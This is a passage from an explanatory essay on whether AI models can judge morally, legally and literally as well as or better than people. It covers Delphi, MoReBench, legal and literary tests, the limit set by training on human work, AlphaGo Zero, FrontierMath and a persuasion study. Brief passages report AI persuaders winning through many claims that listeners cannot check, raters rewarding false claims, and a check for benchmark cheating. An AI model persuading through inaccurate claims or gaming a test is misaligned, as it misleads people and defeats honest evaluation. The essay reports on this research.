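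Delphi also gave answers that few people would. It rated practising drums as okay at 12:00 or 12:15 in the afternoon but rude at 12:30. It rated torturing a cat in secret as cruel, but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" as okay, and genocide "if it creates jobs" as okay too. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi judged it acceptable to spend 15 million dollars on Christmas presents for one's children but wasteful to spend 15 billion. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes before asking a question.

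Delphi could make these mistakes and still have a high rate of agreement. The website received more than four million queries, and at the error rate in the test, nearly 300,000 of the answers would have been implausible. The kind of error matters more than the number. Someone who knows why drumming can be rude also knows that a quarter of an hour at midday makes no difference, so Delphi's verdicts on drumming suggest that it had learned something other than the reason.

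Testers have to be careful with rewording, though, because it can change the question. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the sentences overall and with roughly 6% of those about rich or poor people. When the sentences said that people *should have* the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the original disagreements may therefore have been bad answers to a question about the world as it is, where many poor people can't exercise their rights.

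### Whether an average of verdicts is a moral view

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that systems like Delphi are "unsafe at any accuracy". Some of their objections concern the data. Drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is bad for the drinker but hardly immoral, yet Delphi's verdict, "it's bad", resembles its verdicts on theft. Describing a situation in a few words also leaves out most of what a person would want to know before judging it.

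Their main objection would apply even to perfect data. They say training can at best produce a model that answers as a poll of the same population would have at the time. But "it's wrong" is a claim about what people ought to do, whatever the developers intend, so the system in effect treats common opinion as correct. Talat and colleagues contrast this with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average came very close. The ox had a weight that anyone could check, and they think treating morality the same way is a category error. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model could learn these prejudices from an accurate sample.

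They add that moral views improve through argument. Opponents of slavery, for example, disagreed with the common opinion of their day and had to persuade others. A model that returns a verdict without reasons gives people no argument to contest. Nobody is accountable for the verdict either, since the crowdworkers never judged that case.

Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports what people in many countries believe without telling anyone to agree. This would be a good defence if Delphi had reported, for example, that 70% of people call a white lie wrong, but it answered "it's wrong", which a visitor could easily take as advice.

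They also suggested that if there are objective moral truths, an average might approach them, as the average of many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. This depends on what kind of mistakes people make. Suppose three raters judge a case independently, each with probability $p$ of being right. The majority is then right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3,$$

which is about 0.78 when $p$ is 0.7, but only about 0.35 when $p$ is 0.4. Voting therefore improves on individuals who are usually right, and makes things worse where most of them share a prejudice. (Jiang and colleagues don't claim that there are objective moral truths, and say that someone who denies it can still use the judgements as raw material for a moral theory.)

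Choosing the most likely answer can enlarge a shared bias in the same way. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions, and choosing the most likely answer may be one cause. In an invented example, 60% of people say yes to one wording of a dilemma and 40% say yes to an equivalent wording, so the wording shifts their answers by 20 percentage points. A model that always gives the most common answer would say yes every time to the first wording and no every time to the second. Its answers would match the majority in both cases but shift by 100 points, making it far more biased than the people it learned from.

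The third reply answers Talat and colleagues' remark that drawing a moral framework from conflicting judgements amounts to wanting one that contradicts itself. Jiang and colleagues point out that moral philosophers also start from conflicting intuitions. In a method called *reflective equilibrium*, which they take from John Rawls, a person adjusts principles to fit her judgements about cases, and gives up some of those judgements when a principle seems more convincing, until the two agree. Conflicting data therefore need not rule out a consistent framework, but reaching one requires deciding what to give up, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge Delphi didn't do.

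In their 2025 paper they tried to add some of that work. A new version of the system splits a situation into parts, paraphrases it, and collects Delphi's verdict on each piece. It adds verdicts from ten principles proposed by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". A program then identifies contradictions between the verdicts and searches for the answer that leaves the least conflict. For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi alone gave a neutral verdict. The new system answered that it was wrong, because Delphi's verdict on "mass genocide" and the verdict from Gert's principles were both negative.

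The principles raised accuracy by 3.7% on provocative questions that visitors had asked, but lowered it by 2.0% on the ordinary test, which measures agreement with the crowd. Talat and colleagues could still object that a few researchers chose the principles. The two sides are now fairly close on whether such a model should guide people's decisions. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi is not ready to do so, and leave it to public debate whether any successor should.

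### Grading the reasons

*MoReBench* (2025) scores models on their moral reasoning, so no one has to decide which verdict is right. In some of its 1,000 dilemmas the model gives advice, and in others it must act. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that she cares, and the user wonders whether to force it down. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about the dilemmas, at least 20 for each. A grader model, GPT-oss-120b, then read what each tested model had written while thinking and marked which criteria that reasoning met.

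The researchers tested whether rubrics of this kind favour one side of a dilemma. For 30 cases, one group of experts wrote good, middling and poor arguments for a randomly assigned conclusion, and a second group wrote good arguments for the opposite conclusion. The rubric scores separated the three levels of quality, but the good arguments on the two sides had nearly the same average score, 0.53 and 0.55.

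This is useful evidence for andreiski's view that some arguments are better than others even on questions nobody can settle. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a small bias, and experts' deliberately bad arguments may be easier to spot than sincere bad ones. Still, philosophers who argue for opposite conclusions seem to share much of their standard for what makes a good argument.

The models did not do especially well by that standard. The table gives the percentage of criteria that four of the 14 models satisfied.

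| Model | Weighing considerations against each other | Helping someone act | Avoiding harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1 | 61.2 | 83.9 |
| GPT-5 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.9 | 29.4 | 79.7 |
| Average of all 14 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 |

The high scores for avoiding harm may mean little, since a model can satisfy most such criteria by recommending nothing. The low scores for weighing considerations are more interesting, because pluralists say that weighing them requires judgement. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer on whether young chess players should rely on AI tutors left out that players who stop thinking for themselves may do worse in their next tournament, which GPT-5-mini noticed. Claude scored low on helping someone act partly because it tended to plan a balanced analysis and then recommend a compromise,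 much like andreiski's therapist.

But the ranking of models is not very reliable. The companies behind GPT-5, Claude and Gemini often show only a summary of the model's thinking, which meets fewer criteria than the full text that Qwen shows. Smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same company. The researchers suspect that large models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. They also calculated a second score, which multiplies the first by 1,000 and divides it by the average length in characters. A model that scores 60 with 3,000 characters then gets 20, while one that scores 40 with 1,000 characters stays at 40. On this second score, most of the large models moved ahead of the smaller ones from the same company, so the order depends heavily on how much a tester penalizes length.

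Users read a model's final answer rather than its thinking. Across the 14 models, the corrected scores for thinking and for final answers correlated at 0.47, which could be due to chance with so few models, and the uncorrected scores correlated at only 0.21. *MoReBench* is therefore better evidence of how models reason in their written thinking than of the advice they give. Scores on tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge also did not predict how well a model did on these dilemmas.

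In a smaller set of 150 cases, the researchers asked models to reason within a particular moral theory. Models averaged about 65% of the possible score for both Kantian ethics and utilitarianism, and 58% for Aristotle's virtue ethics, which gives priority to the character of the person acting. They did slightly worse, at 57%, on a theory that derives morality from bargains between self-interested people. That theory is among the easiest to state as rules, so the scores don't really support the explanation, which a follower of McDowell might give, that virtue ethics was harder because nobody can state it as rules. The researchers mention a simpler explanation, that academic writing covers Kant and the utilitarians more often.

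### Reasonable people and precedents

Some legal questions are partly about what ordinary people think. In 2024 the American judge Kevin Newsom considered whether putting a trampoline into the ground counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He suggested that language models might help courts with the ordinary meaning of words. The objection that a model only predicts words has less force when the question is how people use a word, because a good predictor of that is a reasonable source of evidence.

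The same might be true of the *reasonable person*, the imaginary figure whose conduct sets the standard in much of the law. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) examines whether models can approximate people's judgements of what is reasonable in cases about negligence, consent and the meaning of contracts. Courts constantly appeal to such judgements but rarely measure them. The article argues that a model would have to match people's judgements before it could decide cases, but doesn't claim that a match would be enough to justify letting it do so. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) adds that, because reasonableness is a standard rather than a rule, it would be conceptually impressive for a model to track people's judgements of it.

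Agreement with people is only part of what the law requires. In a 1932 American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio weather report would have warned them about. Hardly any tugs carried radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole trade can fall behind in adopting a sensible precaution. Someone who decided the case by predicting what most tug owners did would have got it wrong. The public might have agreed with the ruling, but the court did not reach it by asking them.

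Professional legal judgement has been harder for models, at least those of 2025. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the exam for membership of the Polish chamber that hears disputes over public contracts, and a committee of judges assessed their answers. On average the models were right about 72% of the facts, but their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time. The best of them, including GPT-4.1, wrote documents that looked like real rulings, and the judges thought people outside the profession might take them for professional work. Ordinary readers could therefore have approved rulings that the committee failed. GPT-4.1 is now well behind the leading models, so the percentages are probably out of date, but ordinary readers may still approve rulings that judges would fail.

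Some lawyers would like to use models to check human judges. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests training a model on the precedents a judge applied and on related areas of law, then asking whether her decision is a plausible extrapolation from them. If it isn't, she may have gone beyond her role to serve her own ends.

The precedents may also have been bad. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, although in 1896 it had approved separate railway carriages for black and white passengers. A model that extrapolated from the outcomes of old segregation cases might well have flagged *Brown* as a mistake, while one that extrapolated from the principle of equal protection might not have, especially since the Court had ruled against segregation in two university programmes in 1950. The article draws on the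 legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that judges should read past decisions in the light of the principles that best justify them. But people disagree about which principles those are, so applying the proposed check also takes judgement.

Whether following rules more strictly improves judging therefore depends on the rule. Two drivers who speed by the same amount should get the same ticket, however likeable one of them is, and a model that ignored their charm would be fairer than some police officers. But when a court decides whether a debtor faces "undue hardship", it should consider the debtor's sick child, even though the child also arouses sympathy. A model that ignored the child would misapply the law. A researcher can test for favouritism by changing details about a party and seeing whether the verdict changes, but only if those details are legally irrelevant.

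*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gave a model the facts of a case, a summary of the legal issue, and arguments that another model had written as an advocate, then asked how a US, English or Irish court should decide. A good judge is open to argument but doesn't simply side with whoever hired the more fluent lawyer. So when a model changes its verdict after reading a different argument, the tester has to know how good the argument was before counting the change for or against the model.

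### What readers prefer

Literary judgments can't be appealed as court rulings can, so tests of literary writing mostly ask readers which of two passages they prefer. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared passages by AI with passages by expert human writers, both imitating 30 well-known authors. Readers, some with a master's degree in creative writing and the rest college-educated general readers, judged which passage was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

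For 29 of the 30 authors, readers preferred the AI's version of the style more than half the time. For Roxane Gay the rate was 98% (about 71 of 72 comparisons). On quality, readers preferred the AI for 28 of the 30, and the rates ranged from 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 92% for Cheryl Strayed. With 72 comparisons for each author, chance can easily move a rate by ten percentage points, so the results for Ishiguro and Lee are effectively ties. Most of the other rates are well beyond what chance would explain.

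Tony Tulathimutte was the exception on style. Readers preferred the AI's imitation of him on style only 18% of the time, but they preferred its writing on quality 55% of the time. The AI could apparently write acceptable prose without sounding like him. Style is easier to check than quality because readers can compare each passage with the author's own work. They have no such reference for quality, so no one could prove that a reader who chose the smoother passage was wrong.

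These rates mostly reflect the general readers, who made 63 of the 72 comparisons for each author. If the trained readers had preferred the human writer in all nine of theirs, and the general readers had preferred the AI in 45 of 63, the AI would still have won 62.5% overall. Whether that would be a good result depends on whose approval matters, which literary people have never agreed on. The human writers were also at something of a disadvantage, because they had to imitate somebody else. Beating them at imitation is impressive, but it doesn't show that a model could develop a style that others would want to imitate.

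A preference between two passages is also a limited form of literary judgement. Critics try to get readers to notice something in a poem, and the best criticism changes what readers want from poems, as feminist criticism of the canon did. Researchers could test a model as a critic by having people read a poem, the model's essay about it, and the poem again, then asking what they now saw in it. Comparing a model's score for the poem with an average human rating is much easier, but results in *Artificial Hivemind* suggest this works less well for poems that divide readers.

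### Judgement and the prediction of verdicts

Suppose one model weighs the considerations in a case and reaches a verdict, while another predicts what a panel of wise people would say about it, including the reasons they would give. If both do this well, they will write nearly the same things, so a test that compares a model's answers with human answers, or with criteria that people wrote, can't distinguish them. The second model could match Delphi's crowdworkers, satisfy the criteria in *MoReBench*, take the Polish exam and please readers of fiction.

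Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, claims that no test is needed, because the way developers train chatbots prevents them from being really governed by norms. Sarma argues that a system governed by norms must treat some boundaries as closed to any trade-off, and must stop when it is about to cross one, even if carrying on would score higher. Training on human ratings instead maximises a single score that combines every value. Sarma concludes that a model trained this way can only imitate someone who follows norms. Similarly, a courtroom recording can produce the same words as a witness, such as "The defendant was at the scene", but only the witness has a duty to tell the truth.

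Sarma's argument is weakest where it moves from how a model is trained to what the trained model does. The reward is calculated during training, but normally not when someone uses the chatbot. Training could well produce a network that refuses certain requests whatever the user offers in return. Sarma would answer that the refusal is still a product of maximisation. But years of praise and blame can make a person honest, and she doesn't have to be calculating the praise when she tells the truth. Sarma may be right that current models lack any real commitment to norms, but describing the reward isn't enough to establish it.

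It's also unclear how much the two imaginary models differ. To predict a wise panel's verdict on a new kind of case, a model would have to detect whatever the panel would notice, and that is a large part of what people mean by judgement. Real models make mistakes, which can show what they learned. Delphi's verdicts on drumming are evidence that it lacks judgement, just as the collapse in some models' accuracy on longer numbers was evidence that they had not learned addition. If a model made only the kinds of mistakes that tired or hurried judges make, it would be much harder to argue that it lacked judgement.

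The predictor and a model with judgement should differ most clearly where the panel is wrong. The predictor would repeat the panel's mistake, while a model with judgement might reach a different verdict and give reasons for it. Existing tests would mark the second model down for disagreeing. To give it credit, researchers could record people's verdicts, show them the model's argument, and ask again some weeks later. They would need to do the same with an argument for the opposite verdict, since a fluent model might change people's minds in either direction. If only one of the arguments still persuaded people after they had thought about it for a few weeks and heard others' objections, that would be some evidence that the model had identified something the panel had missed.

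## Whether training on human work holds a model at human level

Like the imaginary predictor of a wise panel's verdicts, any model trained to match people seems bound to repeat their mistakes.

### The argument for a ceiling

The argument is strongest for pretraining. Suppose $k$ people write equally often about the same questions, and the answers of person $i$ have an average quality of $R_i$ on some scale. The best predictor gives each answer as often as the group does. If a program samples from it, the average quality is

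$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \;\le\; \max_i R_i .$$

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a model that gives each answer as often as the people it was trained on can't outperform the best of them, even if it is an ideal learner with unlimited data. More text or a bigger network therefore wouldn't lift such a model above that person, and it will usually be well below.

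Training on human ratings limits a model in a different way. David Silver, one of the researchers behind the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, describe this limit in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Raters usually approve or reject an action before anyone has seen its consequences, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, so a model gets no reward for finding a better strategy that the raters don't appreciate. They add that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, and that new theorems and inventions aren't in the data. A system trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might have used Newton's laws. People needed experiments to get from the first explanation to the second.

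A model trained on people's ratings has a higher limit than one trained to imitate their work, because people can often recognise better work than they can produce. Many readers who could never write a good novel can tell a good one from a bad one. A model trained on their choices could in principle write better than any of them, up to the point where they stop noticing improvements.

### AlphaGo and rewards from results

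AlphaGo was the first program to defeat a world champion at the board game Go. Its networks learned first from the moves of human experts and then from games against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) introduced a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules. It played against itself, searching ahead before each move, and its network learned to predict which moves the search would choose and who would win. As the network improved, the search became stronger and produced better moves to learn from. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion. DeepMind (2017), the company that built both programs, wanted to do without human knowledge because it can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

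The two programs also differed in design, so the human games may account for only part of the gap. The earlier program had learned from human games and had still beaten the best human players, so starting from human work doesn't hold a program at human level if later training rewards it for winning.

Silver and Sutton distinguish closed problems, which have a single precise reward, from open-ended ones, which have many rewards that all seem ill-defined. Go is a closed problem because its rules settle who has won, while making an apology is open-ended. For open-ended problems they propose *grounded rewards*, which measure what happened after the model acted. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. People's reports can also count if they are based on the result, such as a rating of a cake from someone who has eaten it rather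 than from an expert who has only read the recipe. Another network would choose and combine these signals to suit each user's goal, and would adjust if the user was dissatisfied.

A grounded reward for the apology about the missed funeral might depend on whether the two sisters are still on speaking terms a year later. That is probably more informative than a stranger's rating on the day, but an apology with a false excuse might keep the sisters in touch too. Sentencing is even harder. Researchers can measure reoffending, but a court that cared only about reducing it could lock up every offender for life. Grounded rewards could therefore make a model better than people at reaching a result, but people would still have to decide which results matter and how much, because the results themselves don't settle this.

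### How a model can outplay the people it copies

The proof of the ceiling assumes that the program samples from the model's probabilities unchanged, but the program can sharpen them first with a setting called *temperature*. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay the same, and near 0 the program nearly always picks the most likely answer. For example, if one answer has a probability of 60% and the only other answer has 40%, the program picks the first about 98% of the time at temperature 0.1.

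Zhang and colleagues tested whether training on human games holds a chess model at human level. They trained separate models on games from the website Lichess between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text included the moves and the result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. These models surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures.

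The explanation is that the likeliest answer is in effect the winner of a vote. Suppose five judges decide yes-or-no cases, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least three of them are right is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}(0.6)^j(0.4)^{5-j} \approx 0.68 .$$

Suppose five judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A model that has learned their verdicts and is sampled at temperature 1 behaves like a judge picked at random, so it is also right 60% of the time. Near temperature 0 it gives the majority verdict, which is right 68% of the time. With 25 such judges, the majority would be right about 85% of the time. If the judges all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, however many judges there are.

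Weak chess players seem more like the independent judges. They mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, and those positions may have decided games.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players' moves were not varied enough. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same is apparently not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions common enough to compare, the stronger players' moves did vary less. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it. The researchers say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions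 that a human expert could not, since the method only removes errors.

A model can also avoid the errors of a single person whose work it learns from. Suppose a teacher gives essays one of five marks. She gives her considered mark 40% of the time, and otherwise she is tired and picks one of the five at random. Since some random picks match her considered mark, she gives that mark 52% of the time and each of the others 12% of the time. A model that learned these frequencies and always gave the most likely mark would apply her standard better than she does. Real essays differ from one another, so the model would have to learn the frequencies from similar essays, which is harder.

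All of this assumes that the quality of an answer doesn't depend on the vote. Zhang and colleagues make this assumption when they define a model as transcending its sources if it earns a higher average reward than the best of them. In chess, the reward is the result of the game. But when some raters put honesty first and others kindness, always giving the majority's answer removes a disagreement rather than an error. For human practices, the method is therefore most promising where the variation is something people would themselves call a mistake, such as marking more harshly at the end of a long evening.

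### Combining what specialists know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways in which a model can exceed its sources. It can average out their errors, combine facts that no single person knew together, or learn each subject from whoever knows most about it. A chatbot that has learned from both lawyers and cryptographers, for example, knows more cryptography than any lawyer and more law than any cryptographer.

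Researchers tested whether a model can outperform the experts it learns from, using a made-up world of people, countries and occupations so that the model could not already know any of the facts. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about this world, and the researchers trained the small language model GPT-2 on them. In one experiment, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and made random mistakes. After training on paragraphs from 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave the answer it rated most likely. Choosing that answer works like taking a vote among the experts, and the right answer can win even when most experts are wrong because their mistakes are spread across many different answers.

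Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that this rarely happens, because people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions. A model can then do better only if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 50% of cryptographic ones correctly, and the reverse is true of a cryptographer. On an even mix of questions, each scores 70%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the texts about law and the cryptographer 80% of those about cryptography, a model that samples from those texts will be right 82% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5$). It scores higher than either of them, even without lowering the temperature. The proof of the ceiling assumed that both write equally often about every question, which is no longer true here. If they each wrote half of the texts on each subject, the model would score 70% too.

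This condition probably holds reasonably well for cryptography, because few people write about it without having studied it. It is less likely to hold for marriages or manners, since almost everyone has opinions about them and many people publish theirs. There is no accepted way to identify experts on apologies, so it would be hard to find out whether they write more about them than other people do.

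If one expert knows where a ship was built and another knows who owned that shipyard, a model trained on both could say who owned the yard that built the ship. Abreu and colleagues think this works when the model represents both experts' knowledge in the same way and when learning the separate facts is simpler than memorising every combination. It also depends on the subject, since verdicts about values often can't be chained together like this, if Queloz is right. A model could still combine specialists' factual knowledge in an ethical case. It might know both how a debtor's illness usually progresses and what the benefits office requires, and so give her better advice than either her doctor or her lawyer.

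### How far checkable tasks have gone

In mathematics, a program can check a model's work without a human solution to compare it with. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and produced another 100 million by practising with a system that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

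FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the hardest part, Tier 4, each turning a few weeks of research into a question with a checkable answer. As Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains, a model submits short code that returns its answer and gets one point if the answer is right. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI). Astra also solved the only problem that no model had solved before. Its author, Jay Pantone, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

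The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. The other 31 stayed the same, so the corrections can't explain most of the rise. OpenAI also funded the test and has access to some of the problems. Epoch AI checked whether this had helped an earlier OpenAI model. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference could be due to chance, and cheating would have produced the opposite pattern.

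These problems all had answers that someone already knew. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in the proof assistant Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. OpenAI had more success with problems it chose itself, and announced new results on ten open problems that month. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who says the company also tried and failed to solve other major problems, so the ten successes don't give a success rate. thezvi also warns that a Lean proof may not prove what its authors claim, because Lean checks that a formal statement follows, but somebody still has to judge whether the statement matches what mathematicians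 meant.

A few such results are enough to refute the claim that a model that starts from human text can never go beyond it in mathematics. The new proofs may combine known techniques, but nobody had written them down. It is less clear how much checkable rewards contributed, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to a mixture of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work.

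Some people expect this progress to spread. The journalist Kevin Roose, whom thezvi quotes, says that almost nobody is allowing for the possibility that models will go through every discipline as they are going through mathematics. They may be partly right, because looking for contradictions and missing cases is useful in ethics and law as well as in proofs, and a model might acquire the habit from checkable tasks. OpenAI claims that Astra does professional work with unmatched judgment, but OpenAI is describing its own product, and the claim doesn't separate the effect of training on mathematics from everything else that changed. Among the 2025 models in *MoReBench*, those better at mathematics and programming did not tend to be better at moral reasoning. A more direct test would be to train one of two copies of a model further on mathematics and code, then have people compare the copies'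 advice without knowing which copy wrote it.

### Persuading people and judging well

Persuasion is a human skill whose effect researchers can measure. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did paid research in advance and competed for prizes of up to 1,000 pounds. The table gives the change in agreement compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

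| Persuaders | Change (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In another experiment, people could donate part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

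The AI outperformed the best human debaters mainly by saying more in less time. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, a level almost nobody reaches.

Persuading people also doesn't show that models judge policies well, because the researchers told the AI which position to defend. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell when claims were false. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up was only 0.05. Training on human ratings has the same problem, because raters who can't spot false claims may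 reward a model for adding them.

Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Some of this is ordinary forgetting, which can affect good arguments as well as bad ones. But a test of whether a model has improved anyone's judgement would give very different results if it were run the same day or the following year.

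### What "better than human" could mean

The idea of a model being "better than human" makes sense even where people set the standard, though it could mean several things. The people in a practice set its standards together, and each of them can fall short. Appeal courts overturn judges, and teachers change a mark after a colleague points out something they missed. A practice as a whole can also come to think that it was wrong, as universities did about women writers.

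| What "better" means | How to measure it | Who could pass and still judge badly |
|---|---|---|
| More consistent | Present the same case again with irrelevant details changed | A judge who gives everyone the maximum sentence |
| Better informed | Check the facts on which each verdict relies | A judge who knows all the facts and doesn't care about some of the people |
| Endorsed on reflection | Let people hear the reasons and the objections, then ask them months later | A judge whose critics never get a proper hearing |
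| Winning the argument | Measure how far people's opinions move | A fluent advocate for a bad cause |

Winning the argument is the easiest to measure, but after the persuasion study it looks like the worst guide. Consistency is nearly as easy to measure. A program can make a model give the same answer to the same words every time, which no human judge manages. But Khan and colleagues found that reversing the order of the options could change models' answers. Consistency has value in itself when two people have done the same thing and expect the same sentence, but it isn't enough, because people who share a prejudice can also judge consistently.

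The strongest argument that models can do better than people is probably that they can supply missing information. Many bad decisions come from not knowing a fact, such as how often people with a debtor's illness return to work. A model trained on the medical research can supply that figure, and researchers can check it against the research. The judge in the debtor's case would still have to decide how much hardship is too much. But if most disagreements in a practice depend on facts, a model with better information could improve considerably on human judgement without settling any conflict between values.

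Endorsement on reflection seems closest to what people mean by better judgement. It allows a verdict to be better than anyone's first opinion, while people still decide what counts as better. It is also the hardest to measure. A study would take months, and independent people would need to check the facts because listeners do this poorly themselves. Rubric rewards score the answer at once, so they don't measure whether people would endorse it on reflection. Different groups may also endorse different verdicts no matter how long they reflect.

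This leaves a ceiling of sorts, although it is well above what people write or approve of now. If every mathematician rejected a correct proof, a proof checker could still show that they were wrong. But if people still rejected a model's verdict about an apology after hearing every possible argument for it, no known test could show whether the model was right. Someone who believes in objective moral facts would say that it still might be.
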